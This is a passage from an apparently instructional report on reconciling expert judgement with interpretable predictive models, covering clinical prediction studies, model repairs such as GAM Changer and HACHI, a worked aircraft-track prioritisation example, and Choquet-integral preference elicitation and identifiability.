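A second study, *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), tried the method across two hospitals. It modelled when children in intensive care could come off a ventilator. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules. Removing the three most disputed rules raised the AUC at the second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799. This was the best of seven versions, and the researchers thought the gain was unlikely to matter to patients. The review found no major fault in the data, so there may have been little to gain.

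The most disputed rule shows how hard it can be to explain a disagreement. It described children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours. The staff rated these children's chances of coming off it within the next 12 hours as better than average, but none of those in the training data had done so. In the two test sets, 20% and 40% did, so the zero in the training data may have been partly due to chance or to a difference between groups of patients.

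The question may also have misled the staff. They could have pictured a child who was ready to come off the ventilator after only 12 hours, but the rule applied to any child who had been on it for 12 hours so far.

The model and the staff also had different objectives. The model's outcome combined failed attempts to remove the tube with cases where doctors made no attempt, so the model mainly predicted when doctors would choose to remove it, while the staff had judged whether removal would succeed. Checking the data for errors would not have found this mismatch, because every entry could be correct.

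### Risk curves bent by treatment thresholds

Treatment can also distort one part of a curve. Doctors often start a treatment when a blood test crosses a round number, so patients above that number may do better than those below it. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched for these distortions in the old pneumonia data and in many years of intensive-care records from the Boston hospital.

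In the newest records, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels, even though creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. Similarly, patients with a blood sodium above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than patients at 145, which is much closer to normal. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above 150.

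In simulations, the researchers reproduced two kinds of distortion. If doctors follow a threshold strictly, the risk can drop suddenly at that point. If they follow it loosely, the risk rises to a hump and then declines. The researchers built a statistical test for each:

- To test for a jump, they replace the step in the curve with a straight line between the neighbouring points and compare how well the two versions explain the deaths.
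- To test for a hump, they look for the place where the slope changes from rising to falling. They ignore valleys, because many body measurements have a healthy range in the middle.

They also refit the model to resampled data to see which features chance could explain.

The treatment records support this explanation but don't prove it. Some people with very high creatinine may be long-term dialysis patients who are otherwise stable, which would also lower the risk at that end of the curve. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only studies that follow new patients can establish the cause. Changes over time can also help explain a pattern. In the older intensive-care data, the risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps later faded, while one at 80 remained. Human biology did not change in those years, so the faded jumps probably came from medical practice or the mix of patients.

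This kind of error is harder to see in NEUR-HCI because its curves cannot fall, so a hump would appear as a flat stretch. The same constraint does prevent the most dangerous result, a lower score for a sicker patient. If the aircraft aid predicted outcomes, the developers could look for such errors by fitting an unconstrained curve alongside the learned one. A dip in risk for aircraft closer than 40 km would lead them to the policy of radioing every aircraft within that distance.

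### When the model should stand against the experts

Statistical models often predict outcomes better than experts do. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty forecasting studies in 1954 and found that statistical methods consistently did better than skilled people. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) describes later research with the same result, but warns that many reviews mix medicine with fields such as finance and education, which makes it hard to tell how far the result applies to a particular clinic.

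*Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, by Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues, reports a particularly large gap between a model and experts. The model was built from the records of 1,537 organ transplants at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had an AUC of 0.84. Thirty-eight doctors and other medical staff, who saw the same information about each patient, had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

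The staff relied mainly on average blood glucose and whether the patient had a history of diabetes, while the model relied more on how much glucose varied. If the staff had reviewed the model's parameters, they might have objected to the low weight on diabetes, and the evidence would have favoured the model. But adding a model of the staff's judgement improved the algorithm's AUC by 2.42%, so their judgement contained useful information that the algorithm lacked.

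The size of the gap should be interpreted with some caution, because each participant judged only three or four patients on average, and did so from a screen instead of at the bedside. About two-thirds of the participants were endocrinologists, not transplant specialists. The model's AUC also varied widely, from 0.67 for hearts to 0.975 for livers. The liver figure is high enough to justify checking whether any input contains information from after the patient went home.

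Smaller studies mostly favour models, but less dramatically:

- *Newborn jaundice.* In *Predictive Models for Neonatal Follow-Up Serum Bilirubin*, clinicians caring for the babies made 210 predictions of a later blood test. Their average error was 1.38, compared with 1.19 for a linear model and 1.01 for boosted trees.
- *Shoulder pain.* *Prediction of persistent shoulder pain in general practice* found that models built from expert consensus predicted less well than a statistical one, although the dataset lacked some of the exact variables that the experts had proposed.
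- *Self-injury.* In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, the model was right for 67% of patients and the clinicians for 63%, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians who felt more confident were no more accurate.

None of these comparisons would resolve an objection like the one about asthma. They measure predictions against recorded outcomes, and in the pneumonia records patients with asthma died less often. A model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better on held-out patients than a doctor who considered it a risk. Accuracy supports the model only if people continue to treat such cases as they did when the data were collected.

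A model of outcomes should be kept despite the experts' objections when it predicts the outcome that matters, has predicted it more accurately than the experts on cases from a later period or another site, and will not change the treatment that produced its data. The case for keeping it is stronger if the experts dispute only the size of a weight, or if independent research supports the model, as it did for blood urea nitrogen. For a model of choices, such as the aircraft aid, accuracy in predicting outcomes is irrelevant. Such a model should be kept only if the operators' own consistent choices between tracks contradict what they say about the weights.

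### What speed stood for in the aircraft log

The developers of the aircraft aid begin with where the log came from. Three-quarters of its entries turn out to come from training exercises, and the rest from routine watches. They fit the model to each part separately:

| Criterion | Exercises | Routine watches | Whole log | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Speed | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
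| Deviation | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

On routine watches, the operators behaved much as the panel said they should. The gap on speed is only 0.02, and the gap on deviation has nearly disappeared. The fit to routine watches uses a quarter of the data, so its weights are about twice as uncertain as those for the whole log. But the difference of 0.24 between the two parts of the log is more than three times the noise.

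The instructors who ran the exercises explained that they had made most of the intruders fast, so most of the fast tracks in an exercise were simulated intruders. Operators examined these tracks first because the aircraft ignored radio calls and turned towards the defended area. The aid has no input for either sign of hostile intent, so fitting put the weight on speed instead, the closest substitute among its inputs. In routine traffic, however, most fast aircraft are airliners, so the aid puts Track 1, an airliner on its route, ahead of Track 2.

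To confirm this, the developers take the list of intruder tracks from the exercise scripts, add it as a temporary input, and refit the model to the exercise data. Among speed, nearness and deviation, speed's share falls from 0.46 to 0.23. It would have stayed the same if speed had mattered to the operators in itself. The panel was right about speed, and the fitting procedure had accurately reproduced a log that was wrong for the aid's purpose.

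### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first:

1. Ask the experts to explain their answer, and put the question again in different words.
2. Read some of the original records behind the disputed parameter. Look for missing values, defaults and one value that occurs too often.
3. Refit the model to resampled data and to another period or site. A pattern that vanishes may be chance or a local habit.
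4. Compare what the recorded outcome or choice measures with what the experts judged.
5. Find out what people did between the input and the outcome. Split the data by source, treatment or policy, and look for jumps at the numbers in official guidance.
6. Add the suspected missing factor, even if only some of the records contain it, and see whether the disputed parameter shrinks.
7. Test the experts on cases with known outcomes.

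Developers should consider expert error last because it can be used to explain any disagreement. A team that considered it first would have dismissed the doctors' objection to the asthma rule. Developers should also keep looking after they find one cause, since the coma score and the oxygen ratio went wrong in the same dataset for related but different reasons. They should run the second and fifth checks on a few undisputed parameters as well, because a model can give a criterion the same importance as experts do, but for incompatible reasons.

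Some disagreements will remain after all seven checks. The developers can then rank a set of realistic cases twice, once with the model's value for the parameter and once with the experts'. If the order stays the same, they record the disagreement and leave the parameter alone. If it changes, the model should give no advice on the affected cases until new evidence resolves the disagreement, unless it has already qualified for use despite the experts' objections. If the cause of the speed gap had stayed unknown, the aid would have shown Tracks 1 and 2 unranked and left the choice to the operator. The drawback of this rule is that the model may have been right about the cases it is kept from advising on. The pneumonia project lost more, because it gave up its most accurate model altogether.

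## Correcting the model

The aircraft aid gives speed too much weight because of the exercise entries in its log. The developers could lower the weight by hand, but those entries would still be in the log, and the next fit would raise the weight again. A repair should act as close to the cause as possible and change as little else as possible.

*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts repairs by whether developers change the data, the measure of error that fitting minimises, or the set of models that fitting may choose from. Developers can often apply the same advice in any of these ways. In one example, a public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with population. Developers could add data that follow this rule, penalise models that break it, or consider only models that obey it.

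The table lists six repairs, from the least to the most intrusive:

| Repair | What it changes | What it can break | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix or add examples | The records the model learns from | Coverage, if the discarded records were the only examples of something | The records are wrong or come from the wrong setting |
| Remove an input | The information the model can use | Accuracy, and related inputs may take over its role | The input gives away the answer or will be missing in use |
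| Impose a sign or an order | The weights that fitting may choose | The warning, because the fault stays in the data but no longer shows | Experts agree on a direction or a clear ranking |
| Set a prior | The values that weights keep unless the data move them | Independence, because the model may just repeat the experts | Experts have rough figures and data are scarce |
| Redraw the hierarchy | Which criteria can interact | The meaning of every weight in the redrawn branches | Experts describe an interaction that the tree excludes |
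| Edit a parameter by hand | One weight or one stretch of a curve | Any case the editor doesn't check | The cause is known but nobody can fix the data |

### Repairing the data and the inputs

A hospital project used several of the milder repairs in turn. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a procedure in which clinicians refine inputs proposed by an AI agent, a large language model that can also run statistical tools. The agent reads clinical notes, proposes yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient lost consciousness, and answers them for every patient. It then keeps the questions that predict best in a linear model. Clinicians and data scientists review the questions, their weights and the wrong predictions, then change the agent's instructions, the data or the fitting method and run another round.

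At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one emergency clinician, a data analyst and three data scientists used HACHI to predict which children with a head injury had a brain injury. They ran four rounds:

| Round | AUC | Fault the team found | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | The model used brain bleeds, which doctors usually discover from a scan, and whether the note mentioned a coma score | Remove patients whose scan results or diagnosis were already known, and ask only about the patient |
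| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Require each weight to have the expected sign |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one hospital site and 0.71 at the other | Give the two sites equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | None that led to another round | None |

The first model had the highest AUC only because some notes already contained the outcome it was meant to predict. On the cleaned data, its AUC was 0.88. The last repair corrected for an imbalance in the hospital data, which had three patients from the first site for every one from the second. The aircraft log needs a similar correction. Loss of consciousness was a good predictor only at the first site. When the team gave the sites equal weight, the coefficient for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, and the AUC at the second site rose to 0.86 without falling at the first.

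The sign rule in the third round is weaker evidence of expert agreement than it may seem, because the expected signs came from the language model. The clinical team reviewed the result, but nobody had recorded the clinicians' own expectations beforehand.

In the preprint of the same paper, Feng and colleagues also report a model of kidney injury after surgery, whose main fault was a missing category. The default instructions limited the agent to patients' characteristics, although the type of surgery often matters more. When the team added surgery as a category, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. More precise definitions then raised the AUC to 0.73, but on patients from a later period it fell from 0.77 to 0.76. The definitions may still be useful, because two clinicians are more likely to agree on "anticipated blood loss over 500 mL" than on "high-risk surgery".

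UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports that the feedback took less than eight hours, for work that often takes months. The evidence comes from past records at one institution, and tests in clinical use are still only planned. The team could also see results on held-out patients after each round, so the final figures may somewhat overstate performance. HACHI beat a model that was built from a one-off list of risk factors and had an AUC of 0.85 for brain injury, but another AI tool had written that list in place of a clinician. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), a later reflection on the project, adds that clinicians' feedback went well beyond what the developers had expected, but it leaves open when and how often to involve clinicians.

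### How a removed input can return

Removing an input does not remove its influence if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose a linear regression has two inputs, both measured in standard deviations, with weights b₁ and b₂ and a correlation of r. If the developers drop the second input and refit, the weight on the first becomes

b₁ + r × b₂

Suppose the aircraft log also recorded altitude, which had a correlation of 0.8 with speed, and the model gave speed a weight of 0.40 and altitude a weight of 0.10. If speed were removed, altitude's weight would rise to 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.42. Airliners fly high as well as fast, so they would stay near the top of the list. An operator who saw no weight for speed might think the problem was solved.

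Developers can look for this by checking which weights rise after they remove an input and whether fast tracks still score higher than slow ones on average. They can also keep the input during fitting and set its weight to zero afterwards, which would leave altitude's weight at 0.10. Removing speed from the aid would be a mistake in any case, since the panel gave speed an importance of 0.20.

### Constraints, priors and new hierarchies

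A sign constraint can hide a pattern in the same way. If the pneumonia researchers had prevented the model from treating asthma as lowering the risk, fitting would probably have set asthma's weight to zero and moved part of the false protective effect to chronic lung disease. When an order constraint, such as requiring deviation to be at least as important as speed, conflicts with the data, fitting usually makes the two criteria exactly equal in importance, because that is the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. Developers who see such a tie should go back to the diagnosis.

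With a prior, the developers state what they expect a weight to be and how sure they are, and the data can still move it. For the aid, they discard the exercise entries and refit to the routine watches, which give speed an importance of 0.22. With so few entries, the standard deviation of that figure is about 0.06. The panel's average is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.058/√6 = 0.024. Each figure counts in proportion to one over its standard deviation squared:

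(0.20/0.024² + 0.22/0.06²) / (1/0.024² + 1/0.06²) = 0.203

The same calculation gives 0.40 for nearness and 0.39 for deviation, so all three results are within 0.01 of the panel's figures. But about 86% of the result for speed comes from the panel. The calculation also assumes that the six experts' errors are independent. If the experts might share a mistake, the developers should use a wider prior so that the data count for more.

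Redrawing the hierarchy of criteria is a larger correction. If car buyers insist that a low price makes up for a small boot, the developers have to put those two criteria in the same branch. They then have to refit every weight in the affected branches and compare the new weights with the experts' knowledge again. A badly chosen hierarchy can be worse than none, so one puzzling case is not enough reason to redraw it.

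### Editing risk curves by hand

When nobody can fix the data, as with asthma in the pneumonia records, the remaining option is to change the model directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool built for this purpose that displays each curve of an additive model. The user can select part of a curve and replace it with a straight line, level it with a neighbouring part, make it consistently rise or fall, or set its effect to zero.

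A physician on the team used it on a model of which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for body temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were.

For fast breathing, the physician chose the smallest change that kept the risk from falling. A smoother, straight-line edit would have erased a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need treatment for sepsis. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case, even though many of those readings were probably errors. This edit reflects a value judgement, and Wang and colleagues note that they might edit in the opposite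 direction for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger.

The tool has several safeguards:

- It recalculates accuracy after every edit, for all patients, for those in the selected stretch or for a chosen subgroup.
- It shows which other characteristics are unusually common among the affected patients.
- Users can undo any edit, and a history stores each version with a note that they can use to explain it.
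- Users must review and confirm all edits before they save the model.

The team also edited the old pneumonia model, in which predicted risk fell sharply after age 100. When they levelled the curve, the model wrongly classed two more survivors as deaths among 5,000 patients, lowering overall accuracy by only 0.0004. But only 28 of those patients were in the affected age range, so accuracy for that group fell by about 7 percentage points. The tool also showed that these patients were disproportionately women. This feedback could not replace a held-out test, because the 5,000 patients came from the training data.

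The team set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives asthma patients an average risk. Doctors might well argue for a higher one. The edit left the effects of chronic lung disease and chest pain unchanged, because changing one curve in an additive model does not change the others.

In the formal evaluation, seven data scientists who already used additive models each spent about an hour editing a model of loan repayment. They rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it full marks for enjoyment. The study did not test whether their edits improved the model, and such a tool can make people more willing to use a model even if their edits are wrong.

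The participants also disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than applicants with slightly more. Five of the seven found this plausible, because people without debt may be new to borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to make the curve steady and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another left the trend alone, and one wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

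GAM Changer became part of InterpretML, an open-source collection of tools for readable models. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time, but their paper has no results from patients. HACHI applies clinicians' corrections earlier, to the data and instructions, and the model is then refitted. These corrections are therefore more likely to remain when the model is next fitted.

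### Editing weights compared with advice in words

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts can correct a model better by changing its weights than by giving advice in words. In the paper's system, a language model lists yes-or-no factors that bear on a decision, such as whether a loan applicant has a stable job. It then estimates how likely the outcome is for different combinations of factors. A logistic regression fitted to those estimates gives each factor and each pair of factors a weight that people can edit.

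Three experts ranked the factors in 50 sets by importance without seeing the weights. Their consensus correlated with the model's ranking at 0.83 on average, ranging from 0.71 for predicting share prices to 0.94 for common-sense questions. In 100 cases that the model had got wrong, the experts then removed factors they considered irrelevant or added missing ones, which corrected 38 of the errors. Giving the same advice in words to a language model corrected 12.

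The study sampled only errors, so it did not count the correct answers that the edits spoiled. This is a serious gap. Every decision had two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have corrected about 50 of the 100 sampled errors but also spoiled about half of the correct answers. The best version of IDEA was right 78.6% of the time on average. In 1,000 cases at that rate, correcting 38% of the 214 errors would add 81 correct answers, but the gain would disappear if the same edits spoiled just over 10% of the 786 answers that were already correct.

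The comparison does support the narrower claim that changing a weight works more reliably than giving an instruction. Setting a factor's weight and its interactions to zero removes the factor from the formula completely. When He and colleagues told language models to ignore a factor, only 6% to 43% of its effect disappeared.

They also retrained the model without one factor, and accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. They attribute this partly to correlated factors compensating for the missing one. This compensation is useful if a factor is missing by accident, but undesirable if a lender has excluded it deliberately.

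### The corrected aircraft score

After the developers discard the exercise entries and refit with the panel's figures as a prior, they get

score = 0.20n + 0.15s + 0.15d + 0.40 min(n, d) + 0.10 max(s, d)

The new score shifts 0.20 of weight away from speed, half to deviation and half to the combination of nearness and deviation. The importance indices now match the panel's 0.40 for nearness, 0.20 for speed and 0.40 for deviation, but this is not an independent test, because the fit used those figures. The interactions still differ from the panel's, and the one between nearness and deviation, which previously matched at +0.30, has risen to +0.40.

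| Track | Nearness, speed, deviation | Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: airliner on its route | 0.6, 0.9, 0 | 0.525 | 0.345 |
| 2: slow aircraft off its route | 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.565 |
| 3: near, fast aircraft on its route | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.585 | 0.405 |

Track 2 now ranks above Track 1, as the panel wanted. But Track 3 has also fallen from first place to second, well below Track 2, although the panel didn't ask for this change. Track 3 is an aircraft on its route, so it scores zero on the two terms that gained weight.

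The panel's own answers lead to the same result. The operators valued a full swing in both nearness and speed at 45 points out of 100, which would give Track 3 a score of 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. They may not have pictured a fast aircraft almost overhead when they gave that value. The developers should therefore show them Tracks 2 and 3 without the scores and ask which they would examine first.

### When experts' preferences contradict each other

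Suppose the operators choose Track 3. The developers then have three judgements to satisfy: the importance figures, the interaction of +0.30 between nearness and deviation, and Track 3 before Track 2. A two-way Choquet integral can satisfy any two of them, but not all three. If it keeps the importance figures and the interaction, the nearest it can get is a score such as

0.05n + 0.25d + 0.40 min(n, s) + 0.30 min(n, d)

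This gives Track 3 a score of 0.405 and Track 2 a score of 0.465, so Track 3 is still 0.06 behind.

Labreuche and Grabisch, in *Use of the GAI model in multi-criteria decision making*, give an algorithm for finding such contradictions. They designed it for a broader family of models, which add up terms for single criteria and for groups of criteria. The algorithm turns each of the expert's judgements into an inequality that the model must satisfy. The expert can mark some judgements as fixed, and the algorithm can drop any of the others. It looks for a model that satisfies monotonicity and all the remaining judgements, while dropping as few as possible. If it has to drop any, it records that set and searches again for alternatives. The expert then chooses among the recorded sets, starting with the smallest.

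For each dropped judgement, a further calculation finds the smallest group of remaining judgements that conflicts with it, which explains the clash. For example, if an operator ranks track A above B, B above C, and C above A, adding the three inequalities gives the impossible result that zero is greater than zero. An operator can understand that explanation without knowing anything about the model.

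In Labreuche and Grabisch's example, an option that is good on all four criteria is worth at least 1, but an option that is good on only three is worth nothing. Their algorithm finds five ways to resolve the conflict. The expert can drop the judgement about the option that is good on all four criteria, one particular judgement about an option that is good on only three, or one of three pairs of judgements about such three-criteria options.

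Yet an expert may reasonably insist on all four criteria. The contradiction arises because the model in the example has no term that combines all four. Developers should therefore check whether a richer formula or a different hierarchy would remove the contradiction before asking the expert to give up any preference.

The algorithm also has no information about which judgements are right, so it will drop one careful answer to keep two careless ones. If four operators disagree with two supervisors, it will tend to drop the supervisors' judgements because there are fewer of them. Chen and colleagues point out that any rule for combining conflicting feedback favours some people over others. For the aid, if the operators repeat the panel's choice between the two tracks when asked again, the panel should probably keep its choice and revise the importance figures or the interaction, because people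 judge concrete cases more reliably than they state weights.

### Recording the reason and testing again

Every edit needs a record of the reason, the evidence for it, the old values and who approved the change. For the aid, the developers would record that they discarded the exercise entries because instructors had made most intruders fast. If the instructors later vary the intruders' speeds, the developers will know they can use exercise data again. Without the record, a successor might restore the old entries to get a longer log, and the fault would return. A participant in the GAM Changer study who worked in finance said the edit history could also help when writing documentation for auditors.

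The developers then have to retest the whole model on routine tracks that they did not use for the refit. They cannot rely on the original held-out tracks, because three-quarters of those also come from exercises and would make the corrected aid look worse than the old one. If they make further repairs after seeing the results, they need fresh tracks for the final test. Where data are scarce, they should also limit how much any edit can change a weight.

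Besides retesting accuracy, the developers should rank all the sample tracks with the old and new scores and show the operators every pair that has changed places. They also have to check the threshold. The aid highlights tracks that score at least 0.50, but under the corrected score an aircraft exactly on its route can score at most 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45, however near and fast it is. The aid will never highlight such an aircraft unless the developers lower the threshold or change the weights again.

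## Validating with few data and rare situations

The corrected aircraft aid depends on a short log of routine watches and the answers of six experts. Defence developers often have even less, because the situations that matter most are rare and experts can judge only a limited number of cases. With so few data, many sets of weights reproduce every known judgement, and the fitting procedure returns only one of them. If an expert disputes a weight in that set, the data may not have determined its value.

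### Why 40 cases cannot fix 77 weights

If the developers extend the aid to 12 criteria, a two-way Choquet integral will have 78 weights, one for each criterion and one for each pair. *RIGA* (2023), a paper on interactive optimisation, gives the number of weights for n criteria as (n² + n)/2. Only 77 of the 78 can vary freely, because they must all add up to one. The learned curves add more parameters.

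If a panel gave exact scores to 40 tracks, the developers would have 40 equations for 77 unknowns. Operators usually rank tracks instead, which gives less information. A complete ranking of 40 tracks contains 780 pairwise comparisons, but 741 of them follow from the 39 comparisons between neighbours. Each of those 39 shows only that one track should score higher than another, which rules out some sets of weights but doesn't fix any weight exactly.

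The remaining sets of weights are the compatible models. They all rank the 40 tracks correctly but may rank other tracks differently, especially tracks unlike any the panel judged. They may therefore all get the same high score on a held-out test of ordinary tracks, although some would fail in a rare situation.

### Two judgements and the weights they allow

A weighted sum with two criteria shows how this happens. Let w be the weight on nearness and 1 − w the weight on deviation. An operator prefers a track that scores 0.8 on nearness and 0.3 on deviation to one that scores 0.4 and 0.6. This means that

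0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w), so w > 0.43

The operator also prefers a track that scores 0.2 and 0.9 to one that scores 0.6 and 0.2:

0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w), so w < 0.64

Any weight on nearness between 0.43 and 0.64 fits both answers. Deviation is the more important criterion at 0.45, and nearness is at 0.60. A fitting program might return 0.53, in the middle of the range, and the operator might object that deviation should count for more. That objection is consistent with both answers, so searching the data for a fault would waste the developers' time.

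The two answers also determine the order of some other pairs of tracks. A track that scores 0.9 and 0.1 ranks above one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 only if w is above 0.67. No compatible model has a w that high, so they all rank the second track higher.

### Showing experts the whole range

Developers can show experts the lowest and highest value of each weight across all the compatible models, instead of a single figure. They can also show how often each track takes each place in the ranking. For three new tracks, weights spread evenly between 0.43 and 0.64 give these results:

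| Track | Nearness, deviation | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 0.2 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 34.4% |
| Q | 0.3, 0.8 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 65.6% |
| R | 0.6, 0.55 | 40.4% | 59.6% | 0% |

The single weight of 0.53 would have put R first. It would not have shown that P comes first in more of the compatible models than R does, or that P comes last in a third of them.

Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, applied this method to 28 countries and 27 innovation indicators. A two-way Choquet integral with 27 criteria has 377 free weights. In a simulated decision process, a panel of three university experts gave only 13 statements about which groups of indicators mattered more and which reinforced each other, though some contained several comparisons. The researchers then sampled many models that fitted the statements.

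Sweden came first in 74% of the sampled models and Denmark in the other 26%, while Romania came last in all of them. Germany's place ranged from fourth to tenth. The panel had given enough information to identify the best and worst performers, but not to order the countries in between. Countries that score well on almost every indicator rank high under most weights, so the stable places at the top and bottom are not evidence that the experts had determined the weights precisely.

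The percentages depend on how developers sample the models. The table above treats every weight between 0.43 and 0.64 as equally likely, which is only a convention, so "47.1%" is not the probability that the operator would put P first. The 0% is safer to rely on, because no compatible weight puts R last.

When experts review a range, the developers can instead ask them whether any part of it is unacceptable. If an operator rejects every nearness weight below 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.64, and the developers gain a new judgement. If the operator rejects the whole range, the disagreement is real and the developers need to find its cause. Refitting the model to resampled data cannot replace this check, because an arbitrary weight can still look stable.

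### Choosing the next question

A well-chosen question can narrow the range quickly. Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2017), in *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems*, choose questions by their effect on regret, the score lost by recommending one option when another was better. Their method recommends the option whose greatest regret across all compatible models is smallest.

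For the three tracks above, the calculation gives:

| Track recommended | Greatest regret | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.086 | w is 0.43 and Q was best |
| Q | 0.164 | w is 0.64 and P was best |
| R | 0.064 | w is 0.64 and P was best |

The method recommends R for now. One efficient next step is to ask the operator to compare R with P, the track that causes R's greatest regret. If the operator prefers P, w must be above 0.54, and P is certain to be the best of the three. If the operator prefers R, w must be below 0.54, and recommending R can lose at most 0.014. Either answer cuts the greatest possible regret from 0.064 to 0.014 or less. The questions stop once this figure falls below a tolerance the developers set in advance.

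Benabbou and colleagues point out that people can usually make a good decision long before they know every weight, and that finding every weight would take far too many questions. Stopping early is convenient for users, but it can leave a reviewer's question unanswered. If the operator prefers R, w could still be anywhere between 0.43 and 0.54, so the reviewer can't tell which criterion matters more. To find out, the developers should ask the operator to compare a track that scores 0.7 and 0.3 with one that scores 0.3 and 0.7, because the answer depends only on whether w is above 0.5.

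Experts can also give a number instead of making a choice. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric car that costs €30,000 and has a range of 200 km. The respondent says what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally attractive. The answer gives an equation, which is far more informative than the inequality a choice gives. The paper proves that a finite number of such questions can identify the additive models of two people, even if nobody records which person gave which answer.

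The proof assumes that people answer without error, but small errors matter a great deal here. Suppose an operator is asked what deviation would make a track with a nearness of 0.4 as urgent as one with a nearness of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.3. An answer of 0.70 means that w is 0.50, while 0.65 would give 0.47 and 0.75 would give 0.53. A slip of 0.05 can therefore reverse whether nearness or deviation counts as more important.

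Operators find it easier to choose between tracks, but they still make mistakes. The operator in the earlier example, who gave the same answer to 80% of repeated questions, would answer ten questions without a mistake only about 30% of the time. A single mistake can permanently exclude the operator's true weights. The risk is greatest for the most informative questions, because these often compare tracks that the operator finds almost equally urgent. Developers should therefore repeat the questions whose answers narrow the range most.

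There is still little evidence on how well people cope with these procedures. Benabbou and colleagues evaluated theirs in numerical simulations. Siskos and colleagues tested their program with random answers, then with one real decision maker. Their program tracks both how far each weight can still vary and how stable the ranking is, so it suits a review of the weights better than a method that stops once the recommendation is safe.

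### When more data cannot settle the weights

Even a very large log may not be enough to determine the weights. The identifiability theorem of Bresson and colleagues does not help with a small sample, because it compares models that agree on every possible option. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) describes a further difficulty when developers learn the curves as well as the weights. If the criteria interact too little, even unlimited data do not yield a unique capacity (the set of weights on criteria and their combinations).

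The extreme case is a model with no interactions, such as

score = 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the learned curves. Doubling the first curve and halving its weight leaves every score unchanged. The weights are now 0.3 and 0.4, and dividing both by 0.7 makes them add up to one again, at 0.43 and 0.57. Every option keeps its place in the ranking, but the second criterion has become the more important one.

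Interactions prevent this because the score then depends directly on how the curves compare. If the score contains min(f₁, f₂), doubling f₁ changes which is lower for some options, which can change the ranking. Operators' choices can then show whether being 40 km away is as urgent as being 20 km off route. The weights are unique only if interactions link all the criteria, directly or through a chain. Timonin concludes that if the criteria fall into two unlinked groups, importance can be compared only within each group.

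NEUR-HCI avoids the problem by making every curve run from 0 to 1. This makes the weights unique, but the weights of criteria that do not interact depend on where the developers set the ends of each scale. This is why the weight on nearness changed when the developers extended its range from 100 km to 200 km.

Many applications avoid the problem by assuming a common scale. Timonin discusses a study that fitted Choquet integrals to hotel reviews to find out what mattered to groups such as American businessmen and European families. The study assumed that five stars for location meant as much satisfaction as five stars for any other feature. Its conclusions about importance depend on this assumption, which may be true, but the data contained no evidence for it.

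This problem harms expert review of the weights but not necessarily the predictions, since all the equivalent models rank the options identically. The aircraft aid is fairly safe from this problem because its min and max terms link all three criteria. If refits suggested that those terms might be zero, the developers should stop asking operators whether speed matters more than deviation in general, and instead ask whether a stated change in speed matters more than a stated change in deviation.

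### Choosing an Australian combat vehicle

An Australian defence project shows how little experts' statements can settle in a real problem. In *Aggregation of dependent criteria in multicriteria decision making problems*, Beliakov, Boswell and colleagues (2019) considered how to choose a land combat vehicle from more than 15 million possible configurations. The team, which included researchers from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, had 17 criteria in four groups: survivability, lethality, mobility, and a group covering command, communications and surveillance. The groups interact. For example, a more mobile vehicle is also harder to hit.

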